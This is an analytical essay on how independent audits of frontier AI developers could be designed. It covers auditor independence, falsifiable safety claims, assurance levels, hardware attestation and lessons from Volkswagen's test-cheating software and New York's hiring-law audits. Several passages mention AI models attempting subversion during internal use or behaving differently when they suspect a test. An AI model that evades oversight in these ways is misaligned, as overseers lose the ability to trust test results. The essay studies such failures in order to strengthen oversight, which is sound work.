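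Random assignment addresses the problem more directly, and it would be easy to add to a scheme like Connecticut's. The state could draw one of the five approved organisations for each audit, leaving out any with a conflict or without the right expertise. With so few to draw from, developers would meet the same auditors repeatedly, and an auditor might still hope to work for a developer later as a consultant. Banning auditors from other business with the developer for a few years would deal with the second problem. Random assignment also means that each new auditor has to learn how the company works. Keeping each auditor for two or three years before the next draw would make this less frequent, provided that the developer couldn't shorten or extend the term.

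Pooled funding does less by itself than independent selection. If all developers paid into a fund and the fund paid the auditors, no developer could withhold a fee. But if each developer still chose its auditor, an auditor who wrote a harsh report would still lose future work, and leniency in the example would still be worth 3. Pooled funding is most useful alongside independent selection, as in Gujarat. It could also pay for awkward work that no developer would commission. However, if the largest developers controlled the fund, auditors would again depend on the companies they audit.

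Public auditors have no clients to lose and can have legal powers that a contractor lacks, but they are often short of staff and expertise. Raji and colleagues reported in 2022 that US regulators did not have the capacity to audit algorithms. They also noted that the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial-recognition systems for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, until an outside audit prompted it to do so. It then found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. A government that wants an AI industry to grow may also have reasons to audit it less thoroughly.

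AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to want an accurate assessment. This seems promising for ordinary accidents but is weaker for the worst risks, because an insurer can't lose more than it has, however large the damage.

Back-checks are the one part of the Gujarat package that a developer could accept without giving up its choice of auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI could each agree to let a second team, chosen by someone else, repeat a random tenth of their assessors' tests. Nobody knows whether back-checks would have worked in Gujarat without the other changes. But an auditor would at least have to weigh the wish to be hired again against a known chance that the second team will get a different answer.

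## Making safety claims checkable

A second team can repeat an audit only if both teams agree on what the developer claimed and what would prove it wrong. Suppose the developer Larkmoor announces that its new model "was thoroughly tested and is safe to release". If a criminal then used the model to break into a hospital's network, Larkmoor could reply that it had tested thoroughly and that no product is perfectly safe, and no auditor could prove the original claim false.

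### Rewriting a vague claim

The table turns Larkmoor's announcement into a claim that an auditor could find false, one detail at a time.

| Detail | Larkmoor's new wording | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Model L4, as released on 2 March with filter settings 17 | Customers receive a different model or different settings |
| Threat | A person with no hacking experience uses L4 to break into a company's network | The test tasks don't resemble such an attack |
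| Threshold | L4 completes fewer than 20 of the auditor's 100 simulated break-ins | L4 completes 20 or more |
| Test conditions | Refusals switched off, one eight-hour attempt per task, no human help after the first instruction | The test left refusals on or allowed less time |
| Evidence | The auditor holds full logs of every run, including discarded ones | Logs are missing or don't match the score |
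| Date | Testing ended on 20 February, and the claim lapses on 2 September or when Larkmoor retrains L4 or gives it new tools | Larkmoor repeats the claim after it has lapsed |
| Consequence | If the claim proves false, Larkmoor withdraws L4 within 48 hours and publishes the reason | L4 is still on sale three days later |

The new claim is much narrower than "safe" because it covers only one threat. Larkmoor would need other claims for biological weapons or deception. A developer could publish ten precise claims and leave out its worst hazard, so someone else should decide which threats the claims must cover.

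The threshold also has to allow for luck. If L4 completes 14 of the 100 tasks, its underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. For Larkmoor to claim with 95% confidence that the underlying rate is below 20%, L4 would have to complete 13 tasks or fewer, assuming the tasks are independent and equally hard.

Claims that something never happens are even harder to check. Apollo has agreed to assess whether OpenAI's models have attempted subversion during internal use. If an auditor reads 300 randomly chosen runs and finds no attempt, the true rate could still be one in 100, since a sample of that size would miss behaviour that common about 5% of the time. At one in 100, a million runs would include about 10,000 attempts. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises any subversion in the runs it reads and that the model behaves the same way when it suspects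 a test. The auditor can therefore report that it found no attempts in 300 runs, but the evidence falls well short of showing that the model never attempts subversion.

### What an auditor has to see

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. To check a claim about what a model can do, the auditor needs the model without its safeguards, enough computing power to run long tests, and preferably several versions of the model to compare.

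To check a claim about a safeguard, such as "our filters block 95% of requests for attack code", an auditor needs to switch the filters on and off and test the system with the settings customers get. A company can loosen a filter, add a tool or send some requests to a different model without changing the model the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They suggest auditors take a statistical signature of the tested model's answers and compare it with the answers customers receive.

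To check a claim about training, such as "we did not train L4 on its chain of thought", an auditor needs training logs and samples of the data, because questioning the finished model won't settle the claim. The auditor also needs compute accounting, a record of how the company used its computing power, to check that the logs don't leave out a training run.

To check a claim about a decision, such as "the safety team approved the release before we set a launch date", an auditor needs release checklists, decision records and interviews. The auditor should interview people in several departments, because a checklist may show only that somebody ticked a box.

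A claim can pass all these checks and still mislead. An auditor might correctly find that Larkmoor's main product is well controlled while Larkmoor runs a riskier model internally. Or Larkmoor might protect its public service well but store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) where a thief could copy them and run the model without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company, including its hardware and decision-making.

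They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditing standards provide. Larkmoor gains by withholding any log that looks bad if readers treat a missing log as neutral. If the auditor instead counts a missing log against the claim, withholding would help only when the log is worse than the auditor would assume.

### Four levels of assurance

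A reader of an audit report also needs to know how thoroughly the auditor investigated. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can see | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system through an online interface, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, or gaps between documents and practice |
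| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some of the models' internal workings, samples of training logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Every model in full, and any process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself or with the hardware supply chain |
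| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All of this plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice site inspections, with several independent teams | Entirely new ways to evade checks, or unknown flaws in the cryptography |

At the first level, an auditor might conclude that in three weeks it found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the third, it could conclude that the company had not carried out any undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they thought that only the first level was achievable, and that the third and fourth might become possible during 2027 if investment began soon.

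The two lower levels assume that the company isn't actively lying. They may catch a good share of honest mistakes but almost no fraud, so a penalty attached to them would deter carelessness much better than deceit. The levels are a proposal, and their real detection rates are unknown.

Current arrangements only partly match the scheme's levels. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for level 2, but OpenAI can withhold material and the assessment covers only four claims. Level 3 would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor, which would rule out Anthropic's present deal with Accenture.

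Findings at any level go out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, checking training runs and releases as they happen, and monitoring the behaviour of public systems continuously. A certificate would lapse or drop a level when something important changed. Aviation already works similarly, but in AI nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review.

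### What cryptography and hardware can prove

Level 4 relies on techniques that would let an auditor check some facts without trusting the company's staff. The simplest is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. If Larkmoor changes even one of L4's weights, the hash changes completely. An auditor that records the hash of the model it tested can later tell whether another file is the same model.

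Customers don't receive the file, however, so the auditor also needs to know which file the developer is using to answer them. Hardware attestation can help. A chip with a built-in secret key signs a statement of which software and model it has loaded, and the auditor checks the signature. Hashes can also protect logs. If each entry contains the hash of the one before, nobody can delete or rewrite an old entry without breaking the chain of hashes.

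These methods could show that a particular chip ran the tested model, or that Larkmoor hasn't edited its training log since March, but not that the tests were any good, that the model is safe, or that the log entries were true when Larkmoor made them. Attesting a chip also tells auditors nothing about other chips that Larkmoor never declared. To find those, they would need to account for all of the company's hardware. Brundage and colleagues suggest unannounced inspections, rewards for employees who report undeclared computing, and taking apart a sample of chips to look for tampering.

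Another use of secure hardware, which may arrive sooner, is to run the auditor's tests on the developer's model in a protected area of a chip, without showing the tests to the developer or the weights to the auditor. This would make it harder for the developer to train a model for the tests. OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, has tried this approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

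### Reporting how the audit was done

Readers can't judge an audit if the report leaves out who did it and under what conditions. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard template, in which auditors would justify their methods, state their assumptions and limitations, and report on six further items. To see how much of this auditors already published, the researchers scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models, written by developers and outside organisations between 2023 and 2025. A report got 2 for covering an item fully, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out.

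| Item | What the auditor should report | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Scope | System version, threat, exclusions, what would make the findings obsolete | 1.25 |
| Method | How the test worked and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Kind of access, time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose and paid the auditors, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
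| Review | Outside review, ways to correct errors, definitions | 1.10 |

The two lowest-scoring items are those that would best help a reader spot an auditor who lacked independence, access or resources. Only seven reports described the auditors' access or resources. Three covered selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and these mostly described the people hired for comparison with the model, not the auditors. None stated what would make its findings obsolete.

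The scores measure what the reports disclosed, not how good the evaluations were. They also predate Transluce's promise to report which access OpenAI declined to give. A template would make such disclosure routine and omissions easier to notice, since they would appear as empty boxes. But somebody would still have to check the entries, and small auditors may struggle to find the time to fill them in. Rule-makers haven't insisted on such disclosure. Of the 21 governance frameworks that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for disclosure about integrity and two about access.

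### Auditing developers against their own rules

A precise claim and a thorough audit are of limited use if the standard is weak. The main standards for frontier AI are safety frameworks, in which each developer states which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do if a model reaches them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish and follow such frameworks, but leave most of the content to the developers.

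In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes three disputes over whether companies had followed their own rules. She writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns on these commitments, so this is a critic's account, though it includes the companies' explanations.

In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control is arguably a greater risk with models that act on their own, as coding agents do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, which could reflect real improvement, gaming or luck.

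OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developer didn't intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to measure that ability. The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler found the wording clear.

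The same month, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said that Google had done additional safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro all along, but the dates don't prove it.

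All three disputes concern details that Larkmoor's rewritten claim is meant to settle: which models a rule covers, what triggers it, and which version the developer tested. Even though xAI's rule had an exact threshold, people disputed its scope instead. It is hard to anticipate every such dispute, so someone other than the developer needs the authority to interpret the rule before the model is released.

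*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin et al., 2025) proposes a permanent independent body that would write auditing standards and keep revising them. It argues that standards written by the industry lack credibility and that fixed ones soon become outdated. OpenAI, for instance, changed ChatGPT's underlying model and then added image handling within a year. Gallagher points to financial accounting, where a nonprofit board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. The case for an AI board rests on analogy, because nobody has tried one for frontier AI. Gallagher also cites a reasonable objection from the policy analyst Dean Ball, that the technology is moving too fast for policymakers to set good standards and that technologists should take the lead. A board staffed by technologists would partly answer this objection, but many of the best-qualified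 people work for the developers.

### When a precise promise costs more than a vague one

Raising the penalty for false safety claims can also make an honest developer less open. Suppose a precise claim earns Larkmoor 3 units of customers' trust and a vague one earns 2. Larkmoor is honest but thinks there is a 10% chance that its precise claim will turn out to be false. If the penalty for a false claim is 5 units, the precise claim is worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so Larkmoor makes it. If the penalty is 20 units, the precise claim is worth only 3 − 2 = 1, so Larkmoor makes the vague claim instead, which no auditor can find false.

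The numbers in this calculation are invented, but it suggests two remedies. A regulator can prescribe the details that every claim must contain, so that developers cannot leave them vague. An auditor can also make vague claims risky for developers by interpreting ambiguous wording against them, as courts often do with insurers that write ambiguous policies.

Anthropic's recent changes offer a partial test of the theory. According to Gallagher, Anthropic had a detailed but voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to satisfy the law, which defined risk tiers but attached no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from version 3.0 of the voluntary policy.

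The first change is what the theory predicts, since the promises with legal force were weaker than the voluntary ones. But the order of events doesn't show why Anthropic made the change, because a company might also separate the two documents to revise its own policy without legal complications. The fine alone can't have been much of a threat. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which Anthropic would take in within about half an hour at the revenue of nearly $20 billion a year that Gallagher reports.

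Anthropic staff explained the second change by pointing to the disadvantages of keeping the promise. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Even so, his account describes a flaw in the policy's design, because the staff who decided whether a model was dangerous knew that finding it dangerous might force their company to stop while its rivals carried on.

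### When it pays not to look

A developer can also avoid bad findings by not running the test. Suppose a test for a dangerous flaw costs the developer Larkmoor 1 and has a 20% chance of finding one. Publishing a clean result would earn Larkmoor 2, and publishing a flaw would cost it 10. If the law requires Larkmoor to publish whatever it finds, the test is worth 1.6 − 2 − 1 = −1.4 on average, so Larkmoor doesn't run it. If Larkmoor may keep a bad result to itself, the test is worth 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, so Larkmoor runs it and at least learns about any flaw the test finds.

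*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models firms that can pay to learn how risky their products are. Consumers benefit more from what firms already know when disclosure is mandatory. But firms learn more when they can stay silent about bad news, so voluntary disclosure can be better for society overall. The same is true if firms are liable only for negligence. If they have to pay for any harm their products cause, whether or not they were careful, the two disclosure rules lead to the same result.

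Their theorem concerns a law that requires developers to disclose but not to test. If the law requires both, Larkmoor can't avoid disclosure by staying ignorant, although it can still choose an easy test. Strict liability would also make ignorance less attractive, but a developer can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

Protected self-reporting is a compromise between forced publication and silence. Suppose Larkmoor could report a flaw to its auditor in confidence and lose 2 instead of 10, provided it fixed the flaw by a deadline. The test would then be worth 1.6 − 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, so Larkmoor would run it, and someone outside the company would know the result. Customers still wouldn't know about the flaw until the deadline, so the deadline should be short for anything dangerous.

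Deliberate violations need less generous treatment. Suppose Larkmoor gains 4 from a claim it knows to be false, and has a 50% chance of being caught and losing 10. Its expected penalty for hiding the violation is 5. A penalty of 4.5 for developers that come forward would make confessing better than hiding, and would still cancel the gain. A complete amnesty would also encourage confessions, but Larkmoor would keep the 4. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow good practice and the protection leaves no gap in liability.

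### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results online and notify applicants. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. US employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law doesn't require any particular result.

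A few months after the law took effect, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

We can't tell from these figures whether any employer broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges this for itself, and two employers with the same software can reach different answers. An employer with no audit online may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, may be waiting for an auditor, or may have chosen not to publish its audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation,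 in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, which complies with the law but produces no audit.

The published audits were mostly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may not have posted them, which they had good reason not to do. The largest fine, $1,500 a day, comes to $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost far more, and federal law doesn't protect an employer whose published audit becomes evidence against it. The sample also came largely from employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so results may differ elsewhere in the job market.

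More audits appeared later. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 that employers and agencies had published by early November 2024, though they were hard to find. Even a published audit may be hard to interpret. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit should cover only the tool or the whole hiring process around it.

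In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency. The agency had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were real and included the one the agency found, the agency caught about 6% of them, and a fine would have to be 17 times what a company gains from a violation to deter it.

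The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the agency accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the agency no power to start its own investigations, whereas Timko and Schmidt write that it allows proactive enforcement.

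All 32 companies in the review had published an audit. An employer that posts a poor audit can therefore expect two government bodies to read it, while one that posts nothing is unlikely to hear from anyone unless a job applicant complains. Applicants seldom know which software employers have used to assess them. The city could reduce the advantage of posting nothing by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a yearly statement of which hiring tools it uses and why the law does or doesn't cover each one. An inspector could then check any claimed exemption, and an employer that claimed one wrongly would have made a false statement. Laws on frontier AI could require the same of developers, with one entry for every model, including those used only inside the company.

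## Testing whether conduct has changed or only the record

A low number of findings, like the New York agency's one problem in 32 published audits, isn't enough to show that companies are behaving well, and neither is a falling number. Suppose auditors raise 170 flags among 1,000 safety claims, as in the first example, and a year later raise only 100. Any of these four changes would produce that fall.

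| What changed | Where the 100 flags come from | Violations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Developers became safer | All 1,000 claims are now true, and the auditor wrongly flags 10% of them | 0 |
| Developers conceal better | The auditor flags 10 of 100 violations instead of 80, and 90 compliant claims as before | 100 |
| The threshold rose | The auditor flags 55 violations and 45 compliant claims | 100 |
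| Developers report less | Developers submit 588 of the claims for audit, and the auditor flags 17% of them as before | 100, of which 41 never reach the auditor |

Each pair of explanations predicts a different result for at least one further observation.

| Rival explanations | Observation that separates them |
|---|---|
| Safer conduct or concealment | A measurement that the developer can't influence improves only if conduct has |
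| Safer conduct or a higher threshold | The old rule, applied to the new records, brings the missing flags back only if the threshold moved |
| Safer conduct or less reporting | An outside count of cases, such as a cloud provider's, exceeds the developer's count by more than before only if reporting fell |
| Concealment or a higher threshold | The old rule brings the missing flags back only if the threshold moved, because it still can't detect concealed violations |
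| Concealment or less reporting | A thorough recheck of claims that the auditor passed finds more violations than before only if developers are concealing them |
| A higher threshold or less reporting | The number of claims submitted falls only if developers report less |

The old rule is useful only if the auditor has kept both it and records detailed enough to rescore. A threshold can also drift unannounced if reviewers get used to behaviour that once alarmed them.

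### A measure the developer does not control

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected emissions tests. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure.

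Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Repeating the official test more often would not have revealed it, because the cars would have passed every time. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them over five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. They did not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified both cars as Volkswagens. The award for the project was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), and Volkswagen eventually agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

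Other fields have used similar measurements, such as the Gujarat back-checks. Shi (2023) mentions another in *Monitoring for Waste*, in which teams took core samples from roads to measure how much material the builders had actually used.

To check whether a frontier AI developer's conduct has changed, an auditor might use cloud providers' logs or victims' records of cyberattacks. Neither is as good a measure of conduct as an exhaust pipe reading is of a car's emissions. A victim may not know which model helped the attacker, and the number of attacks depends on much more than one developer's safeguards.

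### Comparing the tested system with the one in use

Two of the three cars also went through the official test cycle in a California state laboratory. They emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, about half and a little over a third of the limit. Both cars therefore met the limit in the laboratory despite far exceeding it on the road. A worn-out control system would probably have failed in both places. Cold engines usually emit more, but the researchers had warmed them up before the road tests.

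However, a gap between test and use doesn't prove cheating. The third car, a BMW according to Scientific American, was not part of EPA's case against Volkswagen, but it also exceeded the limit about tenfold on hilly roads. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they had tested. The regulators then investigated, and CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that Volkswagen made its admission after they demanded an explanation. The admission came in September 2015, about 16 months after the university's report.

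An AI auditor could make the same comparison by opening ordinary customer accounts and mixing its test requests with routine ones. Suppose Larkmoor's filters block 95% of 400 harmful requests during the audit but only 88% of the same requests from ordinary accounts. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 comparisons. Larkmoor may have loosened the filters for a good reason, such as complaints from biologists, but the audit would still overstate the share of harmful requests that the product on sale blocks.

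Outsiders can't open accounts for models that a developer uses only internally, so the auditor would have to compare test results with logs of everyday work. The developer controls those logs.

### Looking for a cluster just below a threshold

If nobody adjusts their behaviour or their records to a threshold, there should be about as many cases just below it as just above. In Spain, a special tax unit monitors firms that report more than €6 million in revenue. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found that firms cluster just below that line to avoid stricter enforcement. The clustering shows that firms respond to the threshold, but not whether they sold less or only reported less.

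Shi looked for a cluster in American hospital records. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, uses private firms to audit hospital stays and reclaim payments for unnecessary ones. Officials worried most about short stays, which were especially profitable. In 2013, Medicare exempted stays that crossed two midnights from these audits. A patient who arrives at 11 p.m. crosses the second midnight after 25 hours, but one who arrives at 1 a.m. needs 47. A hospital could avoid some audits by recording 1 a.m. arrivals as 11 p.m.

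Shi found no sign that Florida's emergency departments backdated arrival times. The share of patients recorded as arriving in the hour before midnight did not change when the rule took effect. Staff record the time as soon as a patient walks in, so they would have had to falsify it on purpose.

Hospitals did respond by admitting fewer of the patients who arrived after midnight. These patients' chance of admission fell by 0.7 percentage points, and their chance of being kept for observation, which does not count as an admission, rose by the same amount. The share sent straight home stayed the same. This could have been the same care under a new label, or less care than patients needed. To check for harm, Shi counted patients who returned to a hospital within 30 days and found no increase, even among moderately ill patients, whose chance of admission had fallen by as much as 25%. The deterred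 admissions were probably of little value to patients, but return visits don't measure how much the care itself changed.

### Do AI models cluster below compute thresholds?

Some AI rules depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

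*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four methods Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a highly capable model while staying below a training-compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or let the finished model use more compute for each answer. With the last method, a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴. The AI developer Cohere warned in *The Limits of Thresholds* that compute thresholds could encourage developers to game them. These are arguments about what developers could do.

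No published study appears to have tested whether models cluster below either line, so there is no evidence for clustering and none against it.

The test would be difficult to carry out because there are few models to count. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP at about 30 in April 2025, and the number above 10²⁶ FLOP at two. They expect between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, which would make a test more practical.

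A second difficulty is that researchers have to estimate the compute used for most well-known commercial models because, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out, no figure is published. The table *Compute-intensive models* gives 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok-3, based partly on how long a cluster of 100,000 chips took to train it. If such estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, a model at 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is hard to distinguish from one at 1.5 × 10²⁵, and any bunching of models just below the 10²⁵ threshold would be hard to detect. To find large models from lesser-known developers, Epoch AI searched for benchmark scores at least as good as those of the weakest models known to exceed 10²⁵. A list built that way is a poor guide to how many models lie just below the threshold.

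A regulator could ask developers for exact figures in confidence. If 12 models were close to the threshold, and each was equally likely to fall on either side by chance, 10 or more would fall below it only about 2% of the time. Developers might still have stopped just below the threshold because of their budgets or hardware. Moving the threshold would help show whether the rule was the cause, because a cluster caused by the rule should move too. Epoch AI notes that regulators may have to raise compute thresholds as more models cross them, and the law firm Pinsent Masons has discussed a rise in the EU's. Raising a threshold also immediately reduces the number of models above it, even if developers don't change their behaviour.

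### Random samples and staggered starts

Auditors who pick suspicious cases can't use them to measure how common violations are. In 2011, Medicare's auditors, who earn a share of what they reclaim, found overpayments in 37% of their manual reviews. That figure would rise if they became better at choosing claims, even if hospitals did nothing differently. A separate Medicare programme checks randomly selected claims, which gives a fairer estimate of the error rate. An auditor of AI developers that already chooses some inspections at random could judge trends from those alone.

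A random sample can show that violations fell, but to tell whether the audits caused the fall, an evaluator needs to know what would have happened without them. Shi compared hospitals near the borders between audit firms' regions, because some firms audited far more than others. One Oklahoma hospital had 1.44% of its admissions audited in 2011, while hospitals across the border in Kansas averaged 5.42%. Since auditors target suspicious hospitals, Shi predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rate at other hospitals in its state.

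Admissions on the two sides had followed similar trends before 2011. By 2012, each extra percentage point of admissions audited had reduced a hospital's admissions by 1.9% and its short stays by 4.6%, relative to its neighbours. Audited hospitals also recorded fewer diagnoses per admitted patient, even though the patients still admitted were presumably sicker, so the audits may also have made the records more accurate. Admissions stayed down when auditing slowed in 2014. Some hospitals had bought software to judge which admissions were necessary, which suggests a lasting change in practice. But auditors could still reclaim money for stays up to three years old, so the threat of audits may also have kept admissions down.

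Frontier AI has no such borders, but a regulator can create a comparison by auditing some developers before others.

### Ranking companies by how much they appear to game

A regulator may also want to know which companies to audit first. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues developed a method for this in *Who's Gaming the System?*, with American health insurers in mind. The government pays these insurers more for sicker customers, so they gain by reporting extra diagnoses. According to the paper, this costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year.

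In their model, an insurer whose customers have a true diagnosis rate of *t* chooses the reported rate *d* that maximises

*R*(*d*) − λ*c*(*d* − *t*),

where *R* is the payment, *c* is the cost of exaggerating and λ (lambda) is the insurer's reluctance to game. The regulator sees *d* but not *t*, so it can't work out λ. A high reported rate may simply mean sick customers, as in this example from the paper, where *R*(*d*) = *d* and the cost is the square of the exaggeration.

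| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to game (λ) | 10 | 30 |
| True diagnosis rate | 5% | 12% |
| Reported rate | 10% | 13.7% |
| Rate it would report for A's customers | 10% | 6.7% |

B reports more diagnoses, but A exaggerates three times as much. The measure in the last row ranks them correctly by exaggeration, and Chang and colleagues prove that it always will under their assumptions. They estimate it by training a statistical model to predict a diagnosis from a customer's characteristics and the insurer's identity, then changing the insurer and seeing how the prediction changes.

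The proof needs eight assumptions. Five concern the companies' behaviour, including that all companies face the same payments and basic costs of exaggeration, and that the true rate depends only on characteristics the regulator can see. The other three are standard in causal inference. The most demanding are that no hidden difference between customers affects both their choice of insurer and their reported diagnoses, and that every insurer could have had every type of customer. If one insurer's doctors are better at finding diabetes, the method will wrongly count their extra diagnoses as gaming.

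Chang and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 20 companies and 500 cases each. When the companies had very different customers, auditing the seven highest-ranked companies caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for a standard method that looks for unusual cases. When the companies had similar customers, the advantage disappeared. The artificial data satisfied the causal assumptions by design, so the test shows that the method can work but leaves open whether it works on real companies.

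Their results on real data were weaker. Data on private insurers weren't widely available, so they used records of 37,893 Medicare patients, ranked US states by how readily doctors diagnosed diabetes, and compared the ranking with 104 state statistics. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit health care, a suspected cause of exaggerated diagnoses. But the largest correlation was only 0.29, and the other four were not statistically significant at the 5% level. With 104 comparisons, about five would reach that level by chance. Chang and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and suggest running such rankings alongside existing audits before anyone acts on them.

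The assumption about overlapping cases would probably not hold for AI developers, because each has its own models and customers. A regulator could address this by sending every developer the same 200 written incidents and asking which ones it would report. The answers would replace the estimated last row of the table with an observed one, although developers might say they would report incidents that they would not report in practice.

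### A plan for an AI regulator

Suppose a regulator plans to audit six frontier developers and has enough staff to start with two at a time. It measures all six for six months, then draws lots to decide the order of the audits. It begins auditing two developers in month 7, two more in month 13 and the last two in month 19. The study ends after month 24.

The regulator takes four measurements at every developer every six months, whether or not audits have begun there. The invented figures below show what it might find after the first two developers have had six months of audits.

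| Measurement | Before any audits | Developers still waiting | Audited, if conduct improved | Audited, if only the record improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests the model answers in the official test | 20% | 18% | 8% | 8% |
| The same requests from ordinary customer accounts | 22% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Official scores just inside the limit | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Serious incidents the developer reports, out of every 10 that outsiders record | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

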